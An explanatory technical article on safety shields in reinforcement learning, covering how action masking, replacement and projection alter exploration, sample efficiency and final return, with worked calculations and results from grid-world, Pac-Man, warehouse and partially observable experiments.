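# How safety shields affect exploration, sample efficiency and final performance in reinforcement learning

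## Shields and the measures of their effect on learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that gives the agent's choice in each state is its policy. Training runs in episodes, each lasting from a starting state to an end such as a goal, a crash or a time limit. The total reward of an episode is its return, and most algorithms maximise a discounted version of it,

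G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) illustrate the setting with a delivery drone on a city grid. The state is the drone's position, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and wind sometimes pushes the drone off course. The drone receives a reward for a delivery, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step, which favours short routes. Early in training the policy is little better than chance, so the agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it has not yet learned.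 One common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated return. Exploration lets the drone find a short route but also causes it to hit buildings, and the collision penalty teaches the agent only after some collisions have happened.

A shield is a mechanism that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or changes those it judges unsafe. Engineers also call it a safety filter, a safety layer or run-time assurance. Some authors distinguish between these terms. For example, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "shield" for checks that work on a simplified model with finitely many states. Here "shield" covers all of them, because in each case the agent proposes an action and the mechanism checks it.

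### One time step under a shield

Suppose the drone is next to a building and the policy proposes to fly north, into the wall. The shield uses the current state to check the proposed action. It would forward an action that passed unchanged, but this one fails, so the shield sends a different action, say west. Only west, the executed action, reaches the environment, and the next state and reward follow from it.

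When the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the learning algorithm has to record a step in which the proposed and executed actions differ. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to do this. The algorithm can store the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned, store the proposed action with that reward minus a penalty for needing correction, store the executed action, or store two records, one for the penalised proposal and one for the executed action. Two experiments with the same shield can therefore train their agents on different data.

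### Masking, replacement and projection

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never proposes one. If the drone's policy gives north a probability of 0.5, east 0.3, and south and west 0.1 each, and the shield rules out north, masking raises east to 0.6 and south and west to 0.2 each, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

In replacement, the agent can propose any action, and the shield substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute need not resemble the proposal. Krasowski and colleagues find two main kinds of substitute in the literature. One is drawn at random from the actions that passed the safety check, and the other comes from a fallback policy, such as braking or hovering, that takes over whenever the shield overrides the agent.

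Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a car's policy selects an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and the shield calculates that anything up to 1 is safe, the car accelerates at 1. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for steering angles and motor torques but may not be for moves such as "north" and "pick up parcel".

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) call designs that give the agent a list of safe actions pre-shielding, and designs that correct the agent's choice afterwards post-shielding. The same safety check can serve both. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) convert a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing every action it would leave unchanged. Converting in the other direction requires only a rule for choosing the substitute action. The designs differ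 in the mix of actions the agent tries, and therefore in the data it learns from.

### The safe set

A shield that checks only whether the next state is a crash can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 22 metres from a wall, on a road with no room to swerve. Its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop and will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. A shield that looked a tenth of a second ahead would still let it drive on, because the car would then be intact and 20 metres from the wall.

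The shield therefore has to keep the car out of every state from which a crash is unavoidable. The safe set is the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. For this car, it contains the states in which the braking distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. An action is safe if it leads to another state in the safe set regardless of chance or disturbances. Once the shield has the safe set, it only needs to look one step ahead, because it checks whether the next state is still in the safe set instead of only whether it is a crash.

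The 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues describes how to compute the safe set for a finite model by working backwards. The procedure marks the failure states, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, until no more qualify. The unmarked states are the safe set. An exact computation is often impossible for continuous systems such as cars and quadrotors. A shield can instead predict what would happen if the agent took the proposed action once and then followed a planned manoeuvre, and allow the action only if the manoeuvre ends somewhere known to be safe.

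Oh and colleagues call a shield perfect if it leaves every safe action unchanged and turns every other action into a safe one. In practice, shields usually reject some safe actions too. The framework of Krasowski and colleagues allows a check to reject a safe action but never to pass an unsafe one. A shield is permissive if it rejects few safe actions and conservative if it rejects many. If the designer of the car's shield assumed that the brakes were half as strong, as on a wet road, the shield would require 50 metres of clearance at 20 metres per second, twice what the car needs on a dry road.

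### Risk thresholds

In a random environment, every action may carry some risk. If a gust can strike in any cell, a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe could block every move. A risk threshold, ε, sets how much risk the shield allows. In the 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The horizon h has to be finite because an event with a fixed chance of happening at each step, however small, will eventually happen.

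The choice of horizon can greatly affect both safety and reward. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road gives a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With horizons of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agents took the risky road, and 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

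Papers define the shield's threshold differently, so the same value can be strict in one and lax in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold δ: the shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action available. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. A value of 0.05 caps the risk at 5% if it is ε, but allows actions up to twenty times as risky as the safest one if it is δ. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) keeps δ and offers an absolute cap on risk, λ, as an alternative. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses λ for a minimum probability of avoiding unsafe states, so a higher λ makes the shield stricter there and laxer in the 2022 paper.

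| Source | Symbol | An action passes if | Stricter when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Könighofer and colleagues, 2025 | ε | its risk is at most ε | lower |
| Brorholt and colleagues | θ | its chance of staying safe is at least 1 − θ | lower |
| Könighofer and colleagues, 2022 | λ | its risk is at most λ | lower |
| Jansen and colleagues | δ | δ × its risk is at most the risk of the safest action | higher |
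| *Towards Responsible AI* | λ | its chance of avoiding unsafe states is at least λ | higher |

A relative threshold can also admit riskier actions than an absolute one at the same setting. *Towards Responsible AI* gives the example of a state in which the best action has a 75% chance of avoiding trouble, with λ at 0.6. An absolute threshold admits only actions with at least a 60% chance, while a relative one admits anything down to 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. However, an absolute threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action, so it needs a second rule. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues admit every action whose chance of staying safe is within a margin κ of the best, and set κ to 0.01.

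Neither kind of threshold limits the risk over a whole episode. Suppose the agent must take four steps, each time choosing between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the shield tolerates a 10% risk. The shield allows the dangerous action at every step because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the dangerous action all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster.

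Heck and colleagues prove that, for probabilistic requirements, a shield cannot both guarantee the risk limit and allow every policy that meets it. For example, a coin toss might send the agent into one of two rooms, each with one fatal action and one harmless one, where the permitted risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always dies. The shield has access only to the room the agent is in, so to guarantee the limit it must forbid the fatal action in at least one room. This also blocks the policy that takes the fatal action only in that room, even though that policy meets the limit.

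### What experiments measure

The most direct measure of a shield is the number of violations during training, where a violation is an event that breaks the safety requirement, such as a crash. This number gives little information about the final policy. Brorholt and colleagues point out that avoiding violations during training competes with finding a good policy, because cautious exploration reduces violations but can miss a route that is faster, or even safer, than the one the agent already knows.

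Sample efficiency is measured by the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given return. Steps are a better unit than episodes because a crash often ends an episode early, and ten crashed episodes may contain less experience than one complete flight. Final return is what the agent earns after training. It depends on whether the shield stays active during evaluation (a shield-on test) or is removed (a shield-off test), and on whether the figure includes penalties added only to discourage violations.

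The intervention rate is the share of time steps on which the shield changes or blocks the proposed action. Masking leaves no unsafe proposals to count, so Krasowski and colleagues instead report the average size of the verified safe action set over an episode, relative to its size at the system's resting point. This figure is not directly comparable to the intervention rate.

Computing time is easy to overlook, but a method that needs fewer environment steps can still take longer to run. Shields that analyse every combination of state and action in advance need computation that grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. The online shield that Könighofer and colleagues proposed in 2022 analyses only the agent's upcoming decisions, while the agent is travelling towards them. It has no bound on worst-case computing time, so it suits only agents that can wait for the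 analysis to finish.

### Three parts of lost return

When a shielded agent ends up with a lower return than an ideal agent free of any safety requirement, the shield may not be to blame. Four quantities separate the possible causes, all of them for the same starting state and the same reward:

- V_free, the best return possible with no safety requirement;
- V_safe, the best return possible for a policy that meets the requirement;
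- V_shield, the best return possible when every action passes through the shield;
- V_learned, the return the trained agent actually reaches with the shield on.

The whole loss is then a sum of three differences:

V_free − V_learned = (V_free − V_safe) + (V_safe − V_shield) + (V_shield − V_learned).

The constraint cost, V_free − V_safe, is the return lost to the safety requirement itself. If the quickest route runs through a gap too narrow to fly safely, every safe drone must take a detour, with or without a shield. The conservatism cost, V_safe − V_shield, is the further return lost when a shield blocks behaviour the requirement allows, such as by keeping the drone ten metres from every wall when two would do. Oh and colleagues prove that this cost is zero for a perfect shield. It can be negative if the shield lets some violations through, because the agent may gain return from them. The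 learning shortfall, V_shield − V_learned, is the gap between the best return the agent could achieve under the shield and the return of the policy it has learned.

Experiments seldom report the terms separately, because the best possible returns are usually unknown. Brorholt and colleagues come fairly close in an environment where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. Agents without a shield averaged 30.35, and 99.2% of their episodes were unsafe. Agents with a shield calculated from the true transition probabilities averaged 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. Agents with a shield that estimated those probabilities during training averaged 8.27, with about 4% unsafe. The drop from 30.35 to 19.86 is a rough estimate of the constraint cost, because both numbers come from trained agents and not from the best possible policies. The further drop to 8.27 mixes conservatism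 cost with learning shortfall, because the estimated shield was more cautious and also left the agent less room to discover the better routes.

An agent without a shield also has a learning shortfall, often a large one, because it spends part of its training on crashes. If a shield reduces that shortfall by more than the return lost to the safety constraint and the shield's conservatism, the shielded agent has a higher return after the same number of training steps, even though its best possible return is lower. Whether this happens depends on the data the agent collects.

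## How a shield changes what the agent explores

A shield first changes which actions the agent executes. Those actions determine which states the agent reaches next, so over a training run the shield also changes the mix of states in the agent's data.

### The distribution of executed actions

Suppose a car's policy draws an acceleration, in metres per second squared, from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. In the car's current state, accelerations from −1 to 0.6 are safe. A value above 0.6 risks hitting the car ahead, and a value below −1 risks a collision from behind. The policy proposes an unsafe acceleration about 42% of the time, almost always above 0.6. Krasowski and colleagues sketch how each type of intervention affects such a policy.

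Projection changes every proposed action above 0.6 to exactly 0.6, so about 42% of executed actions are 0.6. The agent tries the edge of the safe range far more often than any point inside it, even though its policy gives the edge no extra probability.

The effect of replacement depends on which action the shield substitutes. If the shield draws the substitute uniformly from the safe range, it spreads the unsafe 42% evenly over an interval 1.6 wide, which adds 0.42 / 1.6, or about 0.26, to the probability density throughout that interval. This raises the density by about a third at 0.5, where the policy's own density is 0.80, but more than triples it at −0.5, where the policy's own density is only 0.11. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that random replacement encourages exploration at the expense of exploitation, meaning the use of what the agent has already learned. If the shield instead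 uses a fallback policy that brakes at −1, the entire 42% goes to −1, an action the agent's own policy would almost never choose.

For a finite list of actions, masking turns the policy into

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s),

where π(a | s) is the original probability of action a in state s, φ(s, a) is 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all allowed actions a′. For continuous actions, an integral over the safe range replaces the sum. In the car's case that integral is 0.578, so masking multiplies the density inside the range by 1 / 0.578, or about 1.73. The relative preferences of the policy survive: an acceleration of 0.5 was 7.4 times as likely as −0.5 before masking and still is afterwards. Under uniform replacement, the ratio falls to 2.9.

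The formula fails when the shield allows no actions, because the sum is then zero. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) handles this case by switching to a default policy.

| Intervention | Actions on a single point | Actions below 0 (braking) | Mean acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | none | 16% | 0.50 |
| Projection | 42% at 0.6 | 16% | 0.35 |
| Masking | none | 27% | 0.17 |
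| Uniform replacement | none | 42% | 0.01 |
| Fallback to −1 | 42% at −1 | 58% | −0.33 |

The policy and safe range are the same in every shielded row, but the car speeds up on average under projection and slows down under the fallback. Two agents that start with the same policy and safety check can therefore soon be driving in different conditions.

The masking formula is hard to apply to continuous actions with several dimensions, because the masked distribution has no simple expression. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) draws samples by a random walk inside the safe set. It also treats the scaling factor as a constant when it updates the policy, although the true factor changes with the policy. For example, if the car's mean acceleration rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the factor would rise from 1.73 to 2.38.

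Stolz and colleagues also propose two masks that need less computation and rescale the full range of proposed actions to fit the safe range. If proposals run from −1 to 1, a linear version can turn 0.5 into 0.2 even though 0.5 was already safe. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) raises this objection to rescaling in general, and warns that it can confine the agent to a small part of the safe actions. It also objects to sending every unsafe action to one safe point, because the probability that collects at that point has no ordinary density, which many learning algorithms need for their updates.

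### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or advantage actor-critic (A2C), updates the policy using only data that the current policy has just collected. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from data that other policies collected, including earlier versions of its own policy, so it stores old steps and reuses them. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, are off-policy.

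Replacement and projection create a mismatch between the actions the policy proposes and those the agent executes, which matters more for on-policy algorithms than for off-policy ones. With the fallback in the example, 42% of executed actions are −1, but the policy would pick an acceleration within 0.05 of −1 less than once in a thousand samples. An on-policy algorithm that treated the executed actions as samples from the policy would calculate its updates from the wrong probabilities. In practice, an on-policy algorithm usually learns from the proposed action and treats the shield as part of the environment, while an off-policy algorithm can also learn from the executed action, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) suggests.

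Even masking can make learning slower and less stable if the policy update ignores the mask. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a small real-time strategy game, using a mask that removed many of the invalid commands. In one version, the agents chose actions from the masked probabilities, but the algorithm updated the policy with the unmasked ones. The policy then changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map (24 by 24 cells), these agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, while correctly masked agents needed 18%. On the smallest map, however, the agents with mismatched updates reached a higher final return than the correctly masked agents (59.6 against 40) because they learned to cross the map for more resources. With only four training runs per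 condition, the slower and less stable learning is better supported than the higher return.

Shielding can also cause off-policy algorithms to overestimate values. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from the highest estimated value among the actions in the next state. If these include actions the shield blocks, a blocked action with a high initial estimate could inflate the values of the states leading to it, and the agent would never collect the experience that would correct the error. Krasowski and colleagues prevent this by considering only the safe actions in the next state.

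### Repeated boundary actions and the value estimate

Many algorithms train a critic, a function that estimates the expected return from a state or from taking a particular action in it. Learning which actions are better requires data on different actions, and projection makes the executed actions less varied. If the car visited the same state 10,000 times, about 4,200 of those visits would record the result of an acceleration of exactly 0.6. Those visits would make the estimate for 0.6 very precise, but they wouldn't show whether 0.4 is better.

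Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing. Proposals of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 all become 0.6, so they lead to the same distribution of next states and earn the same reward. A perfect critic that evaluates proposals would therefore be flat above 0.6. TD3 improves its policy by following the critic's slope, which is zero in that region, so the policy can drift upwards without losing reward. If its mean reached 1.5, projection would turn 96% of its proposals into 0.6, and the agent would rarely try any other action.

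Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a four-rotor drone that has to hold its position. They train a critic for one fixed state and adjust the proposed action 50 times to increase the estimated return. Without a shield, the proposals reach the best action, which lies inside the safe range. With projection, the proposals stay outside the safe range, and the nearest safe action is still not the best one.

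The problem was milder in full training runs than in this illustration. The same researchers tested TD3 on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. When they treated projection as part of the environment, they saw no convergence problems, probably because a learned critic is imperfect and rarely completely flat. When they built the projection into the policy and calculated the update through it, several runs failed to converge. In that case the projection itself removes the slope, so an imperfect critic cannot restore it.

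A penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions can restore the slope. If the shield replaces both 0.7 and 1.5 with 0.6, a squared penalty is 0.01 times a chosen weight for 0.7 and 0.81 times that weight for 1.5, which favors proposing 0.7. When Markgraf and colleagues added this penalty to A2C, returns rose significantly on the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly in the energy system. They fell slightly in the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles and the penalty can discourage the agent from taking it.

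Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting an unsafe action to the edge of the safe range often leaves a smaller safe range at the next step. For example, if a shield lets a car approaching a wall keep as much speed as possible at every step, the car soon reaches the point where only full braking is safe. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent has almost no choice left, so its data from those states contain almost no variety. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point some way inside the safe range instead. Similarly, a shield that corrects gradually gives the agent different data from one that switches to a fallback at the last moment.

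### Which states the agent visits

A shield prevents crashes, which makes episodes longer and shifts the data towards later states. On a 200-step course, for example, an unshielded agent with a 2% chance of crashing at each step goes through about 2,000 episodes in 100,000 training steps, but spends only 12% of those steps in the second half of the course. A shielded agent that never crashes goes through 500 episodes and spends half its steps there.

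Longer episodes help when the reward lies near the end, because an agent cannot learn from a goal it never reaches. But if a shield makes episodes four times as long, the agent practises the start a quarter as often over the same number of training steps. The extra steps also add little information if the agent spends them standing still.

The shield also makes states outside the safe set unreachable, so the agent spends no training steps on situations it should avoid anyway. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* and *Safety Filtering While Training* both give this as a reason to expect faster learning. But an action the shield blocks by mistake may be the only way into a useful region. If a drone's shield forbids the only passage to an area, even though the passage is wide enough, the agent never collects data from the other side. More random exploration does not help, because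 the shield blocks the random attempts too.

The risk is greatest when the shield has to learn what is safe. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) builds a model of the environment from the agent's experience and calculates the shield from that model. If the shield treated every unknown transition as unsafe, the agent could not find out which ones are safe. The paper therefore applies this rule only to the final shield and uses a more permissive one during training. One of the adaptive shields that Brorholt and colleagues tested kept its agent almost entirely in the area around the starting states.

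### Learning without failures

A shielded agent may never learn that an unsafe action is unsafe. Suppose the drone beside a building proposes north, the shield executes west, and west leads towards the delivery. If the algorithm records the proposed action instead of the executed one, it credits north with the good result. The reward function may contain a large penalty for hitting the building, but the drone never receives it because the shield prevents the collision. As Oh and colleagues note, earlier work on safety filters found that a policy trained without regard to the filter may attempt unsafe actions repeatedly.

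The agent can still learn to avoid interventions that reduce its return. If the shield sent the drone west, away from its destination, when it chose north, the agent would learn a low value for north because of the delay. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) relies on this effect to train robot policies for a competitive game. The policies train with a safety filter active and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The same filter stays on after training, so the policies don't need to learn what would happen without it.

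Agents trained with a shield can perform worse when it is removed. Huang and Ontañón's harvesting agents earned a return of 40 on every map with the mask in place. When the researchers removed it after training, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest. The agents had still learned something useful, since agents trained with penalties for invalid commands scored no more than 1 on the three larger maps.

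A worked example in the same paper explains the loss. Four actions start equally likely, and the mask removes one. After a rewarded step, the update raises the score of the chosen action, lowers the scores of the two other allowed actions and leaves the masked action's score unchanged. The training signal therefore contains no information about whether the masked action is good.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a more severe collapse in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their best masked agents without an extra training task scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without the true mask. Performance collapsed because the neural network's internal features remained very similar between states where an action was valid and states where it was not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more, so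 the policy had little basis for telling the two apart.

Both studies concern actions that are invalid under a game's rules, and many of these actions only waste a turn. The results show that masked agents do not learn the rule behind the mask, but they do not measure how often an unshielded robot would crash. *CBF-RL* (2025) comes closer to that case by testing a filter that corrects a robot's actions during training. A policy trained with the filter alone performed well while the filter was active but much worse without it. When training also included a reward term for safety, the policy could still reach its goal without the filter.

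The remedy in Craftax was to also train the network to predict which actions are valid in each state. The network learned this from the mask, so the agent did not have to try invalid actions. When the agent used these predictions instead of the true mask, it scored 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask.

However, experiencing every failure can also hinder exploration. Zabounidis and colleagues show that an unmasked agent can learn to avoid an action before it reaches a state where it needs that action. In Craftax, the command to descend works only on a staircase. When the agent tries it elsewhere and gains nothing, it becomes less likely to try it again. Because the network shares its parameters across states, the probability of descending also falls on staircases the agent has not yet found. That probability dropped from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames,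 and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. Masking prevents this by not updating the action's score in states where the action is invalid. A shield that penalises unsafe proposals could reintroduce the problem. For example, a drone that loses reward each time it proposes flying north beside a building may also become less likely to fly north in open air.

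## Fewer failures and faster early learning in grid worlds

When the only reward is at the end of a long route, a shield that prevents fatal moves can help the agent first succeed sooner, and a short calculation shows how much sooner.

### From survival to speed

Suppose a goal lies 30 steps from the start, and each step a randomly exploring agent takes has an 8% chance of killing it and ending the episode. For simplicity, any agent that survives all 30 steps reaches the goal. The agent then succeeds in 0.92³⁰, or 8.2%, of its episodes and needs about 12.2 episodes on average for its first success. With a shield that removes every fatal move without lengthening the route, it succeeds in its first episode.

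The shield reduces the number of episodes needed to succeed by a factor of 12, but the number of steps by only a factor of 4.7, because failed episodes are short. Without the shield, the agent fails 11.2 times on average before it succeeds, and each failure lasts 9.8 steps on average. These failures take 110 steps and the successful episode takes 30, for a total of 140, compared with 30 with the shield.

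For a risk p per step and a route of L steps, the two factors are

episodes: 1 / (1 − p)^L

steps: (1 / (1 − p)^L − 1) / (pL).

| Risk per step | Route length | Episodes survived | Saving in episodes | Saving in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 74% | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 8% | 10 | 43% | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 8% | 30 | 8.2% | 12-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 8% | 60 | 0.7% | 149-fold | 31-fold |

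A random agent may also survive without finding the goal. If only one surviving episode in 50 finds it, the shielded agent needs about 1,500 steps for its first success and the unshielded agent about 7,000. The ratio is still 4.7, but the shield now saves 5,500 steps instead of 110.

The shield saves fewer steps when it forces the agent to take a detour. The saving falls from 4.7-fold to 2.3-fold if the route is 60 steps long, and disappears at 140 steps. The saving also shrinks as the unshielded agent learns. Once that agent has cut its risk from 8% to 1% per step, it survives 74% of its episodes, so a shield would save it little. The speed-up should therefore appear mainly early in training.

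### The first experiments

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and tested them in two grid worlds, a simple car simulator, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest.

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The 9 × 9 world contained walls and four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In the 15 × 9 world, it had to avoid walls and another agent circling the centre. The robot learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimated return for each state-action pair. It could propose one action or rank three, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. If none was safe, the shield chose a substitute.

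The shielded robots tended to learn faster, and only the unshielded ones had episodes with a negative reward. However, safer data may not explain the whole difference. Whenever the shield rejected an action, the algorithm updated its estimates for both that action and the one executed. A robot that ranked three actions could make up to four updates per step, while an unshielded robot made one.

The result also depended on how the algorithm handled rejected actions. In the 15 × 9 world, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. Robots that proposed a single action, or that received penalties, learned a longer path under the same safety rule. In the 9 × 9 world, a large penalty for violations was not an effective substitute for the shield. An unshielded robot with this penalty never reached the maximum reward, although an unshielded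 robot with the ordinary penalty did.

The car had to drive clockwise around a block, and a crash ended the episode. It moved 3 pixels per step in a 480 × 480 pixel area and could turn at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was a list of the sides with a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car, trained with DQN, learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

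The water tank held 100 litres and was not allowed to overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve had to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to 2 litres per second could flow in, so opening the valve could add 6 litres before the agent could close it again. The shield therefore forbade opening it when the tank held more than 93 litres. The agent had to find the water level that used the least energy for heating. Alshiekh and colleagues tried Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm. Both found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but significantly sooner with it.

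In Seaquest, the shield did not change the agent's performance. The agent steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers. A plausible explanation is that the submarine also has to avoid or destroy other objects, which the shield did not help with. A shield that removes only a small part of the risk has little effect on survival. In the 30-step example, cutting the risk per step from 8% to 7% raises the share of successful episodes only from 8.2% to 11.3%.

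### Pac-Man and warehouse robots

Jansen and colleagues' shield uses the relative threshold δ described earlier. In their Pac-Man experiments, the risk was the probability that a ghost would catch the player within ten steps. They calculated this probability from a model of the ghosts' behaviour, built by observing ghosts in small mazes. If the player stopped making progress, the shield lowered δ to allow more actions, then restored it once progress resumed.

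The player gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. Each agent trained for 300 episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
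| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

In the smallest maze, most of the gain came from winning more often. A win is worth 1,000 points more than a capture, so the rise in win rate from 4% to 84% accounts for about 800 of the 895 extra points. In the largest maze, neither agent won, but the shielded agent scored 469 points more because it survived longer and ate more dots. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the player from being surrounded before it could finish the game.

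These scores are averages over training with the shield on, so they reflect both what the agent learned and how the shield helped it at each step. Even an agent that learned nothing would probably have scored higher with a shield steering it away from ghosts. The paper's abstract claims a larger gain, that learning with the shield needs orders of magnitude fewer episodes. But the published tables compare scores over the same 300 episodes and do not give the number of episodes each agent needed to reach a given score.

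In the second task, a fork-lift robot shared a warehouse with other fork-lifts and had to collect packages and bring them to a crowded exit without a collision. Jansen and colleagues varied the number of crossings the shield covered, starting with those nearest the exit. With no shield, the robot averaged −186 points and completed 16% of its episodes. Covering two crossings raised these figures to −27.6 and 31%, and covering eight raised them to 420 and 71%. Covering more crossings had very little effect, which suggests that a shield only needs to cover the places where most collisions happen.

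### Six tasks with incomplete information

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues studied agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment. For example, an agent's observations may show only that it is in one of four cells. Their shield tracks every state the agent could be in and masks any action that would be unsafe in at least one of them. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

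The shield also blocks dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer be sure of eventually reaching its goal. Carr and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts by choosing among three regions. One always leads to the goal, one is harmless but has no way to the goal, and one carries a small risk of disaster. A random agent enters the good region in a third of its episodes. A shield that only prevented disasters would still let it spend episodes in the harmless dead end, but this shield sends it to the good region every time.

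| Task | What the agent has to do | States in the model | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze with hidden traps | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without a collision or an empty battery | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot | 4,232 | 142 s |
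| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach the far corner past patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 s |

The experiments used five algorithms. REINFORCE, an on-policy method that learns from complete episodes, trained for 5,000 episodes. DQN, double DQN, PPO and a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) with memory each trained for 100,000 steps.

Across the six tasks, REINFORCE agents averaged 3,153 violations during training without a shield and none with a shield. An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agents failed in 63% of their episodes. They were still unsafe after training, committing 1,023 further violations, while the shielded agents committed none.

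The results in Obstacle match the survival calculation. An agent choosing random actions lasted about 12 steps before it crashed, and about 95% of its episodes failed. With the shield, a random agent could not crash and took about 47 steps to reach the exit. If the remaining 5% of unshielded episodes reached the exit, the unshielded agent needed about 20 episodes, or roughly 240 steps, per success. The shield therefore reduced the number of episodes per success by a factor of about 20, but the number of steps by a factor of only about 5.

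This difference affects the learning curves for REINFORCE, which trained for a fixed number of episodes, so the shielded agent could collect more data. If episodes lasted as long as they did for the two random agents, 5,000 episodes of Obstacle would contain about 235,000 steps with the shield and 60,000 without it. The four algorithms trained for a fixed number of steps give a fairer comparison, and shielding helped those too. But in Intercept, DQN and double DQN struggled to find the best policy even with a shield. Carr and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may have had too little data to learn to interpret the information about possible states.

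An agent can also learn from failures to stay away from the goal. In Avoid, a successful agent can earn 991 points, but an agent trained without help learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never reach. It lost 1 point per step for 100 steps and finished with −100, which was better than the 1,000-point penalty for being caught.

A shield gives the agent information as well as protection, so Carr and colleagues tested whether the information alone would be enough. In Obstacle, they gave an unshielded agent its ordinary observations, the set of states it could be in and the list of actions the shield would allow. A shielded agent with only the ordinary observations still did far better. The unshielded agent had to crash to learn what the list meant, while the shielded agent could not choose a forbidden action.

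One episode of Obstacle shows why crashes are hard to learn from when the agent is unsure of its position. DQN estimated a return of 784 for moving south and 733 for moving west. South was much better from some of the cells where the agent might have been, and in the average this outweighed the danger in the others. The agent moved south twice and hit a trap. The shield would have blocked the move because it rejects any action that is unsafe from even one possible position.

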